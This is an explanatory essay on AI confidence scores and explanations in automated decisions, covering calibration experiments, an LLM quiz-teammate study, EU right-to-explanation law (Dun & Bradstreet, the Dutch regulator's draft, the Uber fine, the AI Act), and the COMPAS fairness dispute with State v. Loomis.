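Scores from one model can also be compared across cases. A hospital could sort a day's scans by score and send the 40 least certain to its most experienced radiologist. A lender could apply the break-even probability of 0.10 to every applicant, but it could not rank Ana and Ben by their attributions. A calibrated score is probably more useful than an explanation for deciding where to direct scarce attention.

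All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) describes calibration as harder to achieve and less common than researchers tend to think.

### Whether calibration changes what people do

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people behave differently when a model's scores are calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the predicted probability of repayment, and could then change their rating. Each person judged 20 cases, learned the outcome of each, and rated their trust in the model.

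Some participants saw scores straight from a neural network. Others saw the same network's scores after isotonic regression, which keeps the scores in the same order but adjusts them to match how often the event happened. This reduced the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

Calibrating the scores had little effect on the participants. They reported about the same trust in both versions, and their actions followed the calibrated scores no more closely than the uncalibrated ones. One possible reason is that the original scores were off by only six to nine percentage points on average, which would be hard to notice in 20 cases. A badly overconfident model might have produced a clearer difference. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) mentions another possible reason, a finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that whether people accept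 an AI's answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the AI's stated confidence.

Nizri and colleagues also tried correcting for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, they treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

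w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. The correction exaggerates the scores to compensate. If people treat 90% as 80%, for example, the system displays 90% when the real probability is 80%.

In both experiments, participants' actions followed the scores significantly more closely with this correction and calibration than with calibration alone, but their reported trust did not change. This suggests that trust questionnaires can miss changes in behaviour. It doesn't show that the corrected scores led to better decisions, because the researchers measured the correlation between scores and actions, and a sensible decision rule can lower that correlation. For example, someone might reasonably keep her plans whenever the chance of rain is below 40% and cancel them whenever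 it is higher. The corrected number is also no longer a calibrated probability. A loan officer who compared it with a break-even point would wrongly approve or refuse some applicants, and an auditor who checked it against outcomes would find it overconfident.

### A quiz tournament with AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people who knew their subject well and had both confidence scores and explanations. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents, mostly built on large language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation. They could keep their answer, adopt one of the AI answers or think of another.

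The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and those of a randomly picked AI teammate 59.4%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% they would have got by always picking the better AI answer with hindsight. The question writers had designed the questions so that people and AI would struggle with different ones, which gave the players the complementary knowledge that was missing from the income experiment.

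An AI's confidence score only weakly predicted whether teams switched to its answer. The scores were also an unreliable guide when the two AIs disagreed, because each AI produced its own scores and they were not comparable. For example, when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Teams that cited the confidence score as their reason for choosing an answer were right only slightly more than half the time (Gor and colleagues give both 52.3% and 54.5%). The higher figure is based on about 11 decisions, so it is weak evidence about scores in general. Teams that cited the explanation were right 83% of the time, across about 30 decisions.

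Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question were the most useful. When teams saw one, they abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. In one round, one agent agreed with the players' answer at 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer at 80%. The players trusted the second agent's citation more because it came from the question, so they switched to its answer, which was correct.

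The players were not always good judges of explanations. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested which ones predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that players would choose the explanation. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, although these were poor signs of a correct answer. Signs that the AI had understood the question predicted correctness much better but had little influence on the players. Citing specific evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

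Agreement could also mislead the players by making their errors harder to correct. When their answer was wrong and one AI gave the same answer, they did not switch to the other AI's correct answer in 64.5% of cases, or about 20 out of 31.

Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so they can't tell whether citing evidence caused the better decisions. Agents that cite evidence may also be more accurate, or they may cite it mainly on easier questions. But citing evidence could plausibly help, because a player can compare a cited clue with the question in a few seconds, even if the agent reached its answer in some other way. The bar chart in the income experiment gave participants no such check, since confirming that a person was married did not help them work out whether that person earned more than $50,000.

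## A refused phone contract and the reasons owed for it

A phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. She had less information for judging the assessment than the quiz players, who could compare an AI's evidence with the question in front of them. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments, later gave her information about hers, including a score that indicated very good credit standing.

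The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which ruled on 27 February 2025. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and binds courts throughout the EU.

### How a €10 contract reached the EU's highest court

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by automated means alone. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company had already told her that certain socio-demographic data about her counted equally toward the score. It went to court, arguing that anything more was a trade secret.

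In October 2019, a federal court decided that CK could not work out from this how the company had arrived at her score. The company still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, found that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court then appointed an expert to list what the company had to tell her.

The expert listed the personal data that went into the score (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that all this was true, which would require the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all of this.

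The same data can make one person look reliable or unreliable, depending on how the data is weighted. Suppose a credit agency rates an applicant from 0 to 10 on three factors, and she gets 9 for age, 9 for time at her present address and 2 for her district. With equal weights, her average is 6.7. But if the score used for phone contracts gives her district 80% of the weight and the other factors 10% each, she gets 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 3.4. That is below the pass mark of 5, so she is refused. The agency could fully explain the 6.7 without telling her anything about the refusal.

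### What the court decided

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose meaning varies among the EU's official languages. The Dutch word means "useful" and the Romanian one "relevant", while the German and English words can mean either that information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so information that is relevant but incomprehensible does not qualify as meaningful.

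The court then considered what the information is for. The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The court therefore held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form.

A company can't satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't avoid the duty because its system is complicated.

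The judges let the Vienna court decide what explanation would be enough for CK, but made some suggestions from paragraph 60 onward. They cited EU guidelines that advise companies to find simple ways to tell people the rationale or criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. In paragraph 62, they said the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. In the invented example, the agency could tell the applicant that she would have reached the pass mark if her district had been rated 4 instead of 2.

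The CJEU also addressed the contradictory score. If the Vienna court found that the phone company had relied on a different profile from the one CK saw, she could demand to see that profile, and Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why the two differed. The press summary, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the CJEU only interprets EU law in such cases, so the Vienna court still had to settle the dispute.

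Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, objects that people now have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. Taken literally, this goes too far, because a company that describes a procedure it didn't use has not explained the procedure "actually applied". But it may be hard for anyone to find out that the description is false. CK had reason to be suspicious because the very good score she was shown didn't fit with the refusal. If the company had shown her a poor score and false weights, she would probably have believed them. The expert's list would have let her check, but the CJEU did not adopt it.

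Metikoš (2025) observes in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg* that a formula that means nothing to CK could still help a computer scientist examine the system. The court held only that a formula is not a sufficient explanation, so companies remain free to supply one as well. It would have been better to require both a short explanation for the person and the technical details for an expert acting on her behalf.

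### Trade secrets

Austrian law had supported Dun & Bradstreet's claim of secrecy because, as a rule, it denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a country to decide the matter in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

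This means somebody independent can look at the formula even if CK can't. But Metikoš expects companies to use the procedure to delay, since data protection authorities are already overloaded. CK's case makes this plausible. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract.

Companies often claim secrecy without much basis. According to Metikoš, the CJEU's legal adviser on the case thought that describing how a system works would seldom infringe anyone else's rights. Metikoš also notes that Twitter, Uber and Ola have all failed with secrecy claims. The Dutch bank Bunq succeeded with a different argument, that people could use an explanation to evade its fraud detection.

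### A score, a cause and a justification

Like Ana, the applicant in the invented example can do little with a score alone. A causal explanation tells her that her district lowered the score to 3.4, so she can correct her address if it is out of date. If the address is right, she might ask for a justification for using her district to decide whether she can have a phone contract.

The agency could reply that people in her district miss more payments than average. This is evidence that the rule predicts something, which is necessary to justify it but not sufficient. She could respond that she has never missed a payment, or that the phone company could protect itself with a small deposit. She might also suspect that the district is a proxy for ethnic origin. A rule that a lender could defend for a large mortgage may be unreasonable for a €10-a-month phone contract. Answering her requires a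 policy that somebody is prepared to defend and a person with the authority to change the decision.

It also matters which company has to explain the refusal. The credit agency knows how it calculated the score, but the phone company set the minimum score, so each could refer her to the other. The CJEU partly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can count as the automated decision if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily. The agency therefore owes her the causal explanation, but the phone company is still better placed to justify the minimum it set.

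The CJEU's judgment in CK's case requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it reached its result, but does not address whether the rule behind that result was fair or sensible. CK can raise that question when she contests the decision, or under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

### The case for counterfactuals, and a loan refused in Finland

The suggestion in paragraph 62 closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued earlier, with Luciano Floridi, that the GDPR entitled people only to general information about a system, not to an explanation of a particular decision. The CJEU has now rejected that reading, as Metikoš notes, but accepted something like counterfactual explanations.

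Wachter and colleagues thought companies should offer counterfactuals whether or not the law required them. They argued that a counterfactual can help someone understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. It also reveals little about how the company's model works.

To find a counterfactual, they search for altered inputs x′ that produce the desired output y′ while staying as close as possible to the person's real inputs x. The search minimises

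λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and λ is increased until the search gets close enough to it. The second term measures how far the inputs have moved:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical spread of input k across the population. Dividing by it makes euros comparable with years. Suppose the typical spread is €8,000 for income and four years for time at an address. An extra €4,000 of income is then a change of 0.5, while another four years at the address is a change of 1. If either would have got the applicant her contract, the method reports the income. (She may still find it easier to stay where she is for four years than to get a raise.)

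A refusal can have several true counterfactuals, and the company usually chooses which to report. If it tells the applicant about the €4,000, it doesn't have to mention that an address on the other side of town would also have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem in relation to discrimination. If changing someone's race would change the decision, then the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Companies could reduce the problem by letting people pick a factor to ask about. CK could then ask whether a different address would have changed the result, and the company would have to run the model and tell her.

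An accurate counterfactual also doesn't show that the rule behind it is acceptable. PPC Land (2026) describes a case from Finland in which an automated system refused a man a loan. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. This was useless as advice and didn't justify the refusal. It would be unfair to refuse a particular man because of his sex and language even if a lender could show that women or Swedish speakers repay more reliably on average.

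The counterfactuals still helped him, because they showed him exactly what to object to. The case led to a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms. If the lender had reported only that a higher income would have been enough, he might never have learned about the other counterfactuals. So counterfactuals are a good starting point for contesting a decision, as long as the company doesn't control which ones the person sees.

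### The Dutch regulator's draft

The CJEU left open much of what "meaningful" requires. *Going beyond computer says no* (2026) uses technical standards from computer science and US agencies in an attempt to fill the gap. The most detailed official attempt is a 31-page draft that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published in April 2026.

Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises the two kinds of explanation that the AP wants. Organisations should always give a general explanation, usually before the decision, of the types of data they may use and how much each factor counts overall. On request, they should also give a personal explanation, including the data they used about the person, the weight of each factor in her case, any intermediate scores, and how these led to the result. They normally have a month to reply.

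This is more detail than the CJEU required, and it could easily overwhelm people, so the AP suggests presenting it in layers. The person first sees the decision, her rights and the most relevant data, and can then click through to the rest. The AP also wants plain wording. It would not accept a letter saying that an applicant scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1", and prefers one saying that the size of the loan was the most important factor.

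The draft discusses feature attributions and counterfactuals as ways to explain complex models. But according to PPC Land, the AP cites a study that found no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. Companies may have to add information. The AP knows of no adequate technique for the most opaque models, and it wants organisations to find out before they deploy a model whether they will be able to explain its decisions. This could keep some opaque models out of automated decisions, which is close to what Rudin wants for a different reason.

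Organisations could comment until 26 May. The AP planned to publish the guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. No final version appears to be out yet, so these details may change.

Many organisations are far from complying. In October 2026, the AP reported on 29 debt collection agencies, some of which used AI and social media to estimate whether people could pay. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that some of the agencies' decisions were fully automated, in breach of the law, and that agencies often didn't know which rules applied. The AP told them to explain clearly to debtors how they use algorithms. The industry association supported the recommendations but said it couldn't judge whether the sample was typical of its members. In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five didn't know they could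 ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The AP found that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while they were blocked. The French regulator, CNIL, first received the complaints, and its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a complete absence of human involvement. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

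Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that only one GDPR fine has been larger, €1.2 billion against Meta. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision. The company disputes some of the facts and the size of the fine. It denies ever automating a permanent deactivation, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

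On the AP's view of the facts, these suspensions would have been unlawful even with better explanations. The GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with such serious effects unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the company must provide safeguards. But the drivers also needed reasons in order to defend themselves. Uber's systems flagged some of them as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare. To answer that, for example by showing that a road was closed, a driver needs to know which trip the system flagged, not only that Uber suspects fraud.

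The United Kingdom has loosened its version of these rules since it left the EU. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a 2025 law lets companies automate more decisions on the basis of their own legitimate interests. Companies must still inform people and give them a way to contest a decision and get a human review. The law firm doesn't think the change would necessarily have made Uber's process legal in the UK.

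### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in this respect because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone who believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

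High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide on welfare benefits. The Act also classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but Article 86 excludes these infrastructure systems. If a grid operator cut off a neighbourhood on an AI's advice, the residents could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation. Another part of the Act does require developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them, such as the grid operator, to interpret the output.

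The exception makes some sense, because an operator protecting the grid seldom makes a decision about a particular person. But a household that loses its heating might want reasons as much as CK did, particularly if the same district is always cut off first.

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that a new law moved the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, but it depends on which systems the Act classifies as high-risk, so it is doubtful that people can make much use of it before December 2027.

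The CJEU has not yet interpreted Article 86. Metikoš hopes the court will read it more generously than the GDPR, perhaps even as requiring interpretable models, though the article's wording doesn't obviously go that far.

### Notices and new rules in the United States

US law required lenders to give reasons long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that turns someone down must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender owes this "adverse-action notice" whether a person or a program made the decision. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough, so a letter containing only a number wouldn't be either.

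But the reasons can be very short. The official commentary on the regulations says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. For scoring systems, the lender may compare an applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants, although the two comparisons can produce different main reasons, as they did for Ana. The notice identifies which causes to look into, but it doesn't state how much would have to change, and it doesn't justify the lender's policy.

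California's new privacy regulations go further. From 1 January 2027, businesses must explain the logic of automated systems that wholly or largely replace human judgement in important decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs and health care. People will be able to ask how the system processed their data and how the business used the result, but businesses can withhold trade secrets.

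Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that was to require companies to give people the main reasons for an unfavourable decision and a chance to correct the data and appeal. The state has since changed its plans, and its rules are also due in January 2027.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

Companies and courts have their own reasons to explain decisions. The AP suggests that good explanations can spare organisations unnecessary objections, and a 2026 study of court rulings found something similar. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that researchers there and at Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

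On a scale from 1 to 7, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, participants leaned slightly toward appealing.

Whether this helps the person depends on whether the ruling was right. Appeals take time and money, so someone with a hopeless case is better off not filing one. But someone with a good case who doesn't appeal may lose the only chance to correct a mistake. The reported results don't distinguish between these two groups.

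Suppose a court rules against 100 people and is wrong about 20 of them. Without explanations, 60% of both groups appeal. The table compares two kinds of explanation that would reduce the total number of appeals by the same amount:

| | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 80 right rulings | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| An explanation that reassures everyone equally | 8 | 32 | 40 |
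| An explanation that helps people spot mistakes | 16 | 24 | 40 |

A court that counted only the total would rate the two explanations equally, but 12 people with good cases never appeal when given the first, compared with four when given the second.

The participants' reasons for trusting the process make the first kind a real possibility. The researchers attributed 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling of respect. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations signal that the court takes people's need to understand seriously. Courts ought to show respect to people who lose as well as to those who win, but a polite explanation can make someone feel respected even if it is inaccurate or omits the fact they would need for an appeal. Such an explanation is what Metikoš calls a "procedural sedative", information that calms people without helping them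 contest the decision.

The study can't show how common this would be in practice. Participants imagined a ruling, with no money or liberty at stake and no lawyer to advise them, and reported what they intended to do. Researchers could learn more by giving people detailed case files, planting errors in some rulings, and counting appeals against sound and faulty rulings separately.

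## The COMPAS recidivism score and the dispute over its fairness

By 2016, courts in parts of the United States were using COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as equivant and treats the calculation as a trade secret. In 2016, the US news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. The data it collected fuelled intense debate and research on algorithmic fairness, as Barenstein (2019) recounts in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*.

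### What COMPAS reports

Officials fill in a questionnaire using the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The software then rates the risk of misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a new violent crime, each from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A separate part of the COMPAS report covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for addiction.

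The score describes how people with similar histories behave, so an individual's score can look strange. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) cites an example from the state prison department's guidance. A defendant who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision before will get a medium or high violence score, even with no violent offence on record.

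Probation and parole departments were the first to use risk tools like this, and they used them to plan supervision and treatment. Judges later began to see the scores at sentencing. In Broward County, Florida, officials mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial.

### ProPublica's audit

For the audit described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the pretrial cases and matched them by name and date of birth to later court and jail records. A person counted as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. The main comparison covered the 7,214 people with two years of records and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

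| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Medium or high score, among people who did not reoffend (false-positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score, among people who reoffended (false-negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among people with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

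ProPublica based its accusation on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score.

Northpointe replied with the kind of comparison in the last row. Defendants with a medium or high score have roughly the same chance of reoffending whether they are Black or white. Other critics of the audit found that each score meant about the same risk for both groups, a property called calibration within groups. They also argued that ProPublica's cutoff for "higher risk" was too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tried the higher cutoff they preferred and still found a large gap in error rates.

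The exact percentages deserve some caution because ProPublica found that 3.75% of the 400 matches it checked by hand were wrong, and Barenstein reports an important problem with the two-year datasets. Defendants who spent part of the two years in custody also had less opportunity to reoffend. But Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed mainly about which row of the table measures fairness, rather than about the numbers themselves.

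### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the rows constrain one another. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. A medium or high score counts as a flag, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates.

The people who reoffend and have a flag make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people who have a flag and don't reoffend. Dividing these wrong flags by the share of the group that doesn't reoffend, 1 − p, gives

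FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,500 people, and the groups differ only in their base rates:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 750 | 600 |
| Reoffend and have a flag | 525 | 420 |
| Don't reoffend | 750 | 900 |
| Don't reoffend but have a flag | 350 | 280 |
| False-positive rate | 350/750 = 0.47 | 280/900 = 0.31 |

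In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend, and it misses 30% of reoffenders. But a person who won't reoffend is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher reoffending rate.

The developer could lower that group's false-positive rate to 0.31, but only by letting the PPV differ between the groups or by missing more reoffenders. If the tool still caught 525 reoffenders and wrongly flagged only 233 people, the PPV would rise to 0.69, and a flag would mean a higher risk in one group than in the other. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the tool could catch only 350 of the 750 reoffenders, and the false-negative rate would rise from 0.30 to 0.53. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

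The formula fits the Broward data. If Black defendants' base rate had been 39%, the same as white defendants', and their PPV and false-negative rate had not changed, their false-positive rate would have been 27% instead of 45%. On this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false-positive rates between the two groups.

That doesn't make the gap harmless, and the base rates are open to question. The records show arrests and charges, which depend on the police as well as on the people they arrest. If officers arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. COMPAS would then look equally reliable for both groups partly because the records used to test it are distorted in the same way, much as the pneumonia records obscured the danger of asthma. ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who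 raised this possibility about a different risk score.

The formula also does not determine which measure should take priority. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, and notes that the harm depends on what a flag leads to. She considers a simple policy under which flagged defendants get the longest sentence allowed and everyone else gets the shortest. If the two sentences differ by a year, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months, longer than white defendants. If a flag leads to a place on a treatment programme, a false positive may benefit the person. It seems reasonable to give false positives the most weight when a flag can lead to loss of liberty, as it could in Broward County.

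### An audit that needed no explanation

ProPublica found the difference in error rates using the scores, the outcomes and each defendant's race, without knowing how COMPAS works. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe told the reporters the basics of the formula shortly before publication but did not share the specific calculations.

The full formula would not have revealed the gap either, because error rates also depend on the people a model is applied to. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) demonstrates this with a very simple model, which predicts an arrest within two years for anyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for anyone older. The rule is easy to understand and doesn't mention race. Yet when Rudin and colleagues applied it to the Broward data, its false-positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for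 Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false-negative rate was about ten points lower. The Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27, compared with 33 for the white defendants.

An auditor therefore has to count outcomes by group even when the model is readable, as with Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model. But the counts show only whether a gap exists. Finding the cause of the gap, or checking whether one person's score is wrong, requires knowing something about how the model calculates scores.

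### Race or age

ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression that controlled for age, sex, previous offences and later reoffending. With these controls, it reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

Rudin and colleagues think the effect the regression attributed to race was due to age. Northpointe's documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum in which every year of age counts the same. To test that description, Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores against age. People with no record before their current arrest should have the lowest score for their age, so the lower edge of the plot should show how much age alone contributes. That edge would be a straight line if the documentation were right, but it was bent. Each year lowered the general score by 0.056 up to the age of about 33, and by only 0.021 after 50.

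Rudin and colleagues then subtracted this age effect and trained several models to predict the rest of each score. Including race as an input barely improved the predictions, lowering the most accurate model's typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

Their criticism that ProPublica treated the effect of age as linear is not entirely accurate, because ProPublica's published table sorts people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The bands could still mislead, since they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, and Black defendants in the middle band may well have been younger than white ones.

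The reconstruction is also incomplete. Rudin and colleagues had no answers to many of the survey questions, and criminal history explained surprisingly little of the variation in scores that remained after they removed the effect of age. They acknowledge that only the developer can check their hypotheses. Researchers spent years trying to infer from a scatter plot whether race was an input and how much each year of age counted, which anyone with the formula could have looked up.

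A formula that omits race can still include proxies, which are inputs that stand in for it. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard a person finds it, compared with others, to get a job that pays above the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues consider this a direct proxy for socio-economic status, and worry that the score may rely more on such questions than on past crimes. An auditor who could see the weights would know whether this question affects the risk score, and could remove it and measure how accuracy and error rates change. A model's owner can make post-hoc explanations misleading, so an auditor cannot rely on them alone.

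### The wrong answer on Glenn Rodríguez's form

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the wrong entry on his form only after the decision, and he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues conclude that the scoring has to be open too, because letting people see their inputs is not enough.

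Ana, the loan applicant, could have put the correct number of missed payments into the lender's formula and seen the result change. Northpointe could have done the same for Rodríguez without publishing anything. It could have provided a counterfactual explanation by rerunning the software with the corrected answer and reporting the new score.

His case may not be rare. Rudin and colleagues list people in Broward County who got low scores for violence despite long records. One had 40 previous charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and scored 1. Nobody outside the company can tell whether somebody entered their histories wrongly or the software counted something in their favour.

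Longer forms are more likely to contain mistakes. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, so if 1% of entries were wrong and the errors were independent, about three-quarters of forms would contain at least one error and about 40% would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they suggest that this error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form. Many of the errors might not affect the risk score, either. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant states that the vast majority of the 137 items concern needs and are not used in the score.

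Data-entry errors can make even a transparent system's scores wrong, and transparency helps only if somebody checks the entries in time. In California, somebody incorrectly entered a defendant's criminal history into a transparent scoring system much simpler than COMPAS. The defendant was released and murdered a bystander before his trial.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis argued in court that the secrecy of COMPAS was unlawful. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risks it measured. The judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's history under supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five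 under supervision.

On appeal, Loomis claimed that the score violated his right to due process. A defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how the software weighed each factor. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. The judges responded to his objection about secrecy by reasoning that he had seen everything the sentencing judge had seen. His report listed 21 questions with his answers, such as the number of times he had been arrested, and he could check those answers. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

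Rodríguez's case shows the weakness in this reasoning. A defendant who finds a wrong answer still can't show that it mattered, and one whose answers are all correct can't dispute the weights. Nor does it help that the judge knew no more than Loomis did, since that means neither of them could evaluate the score.

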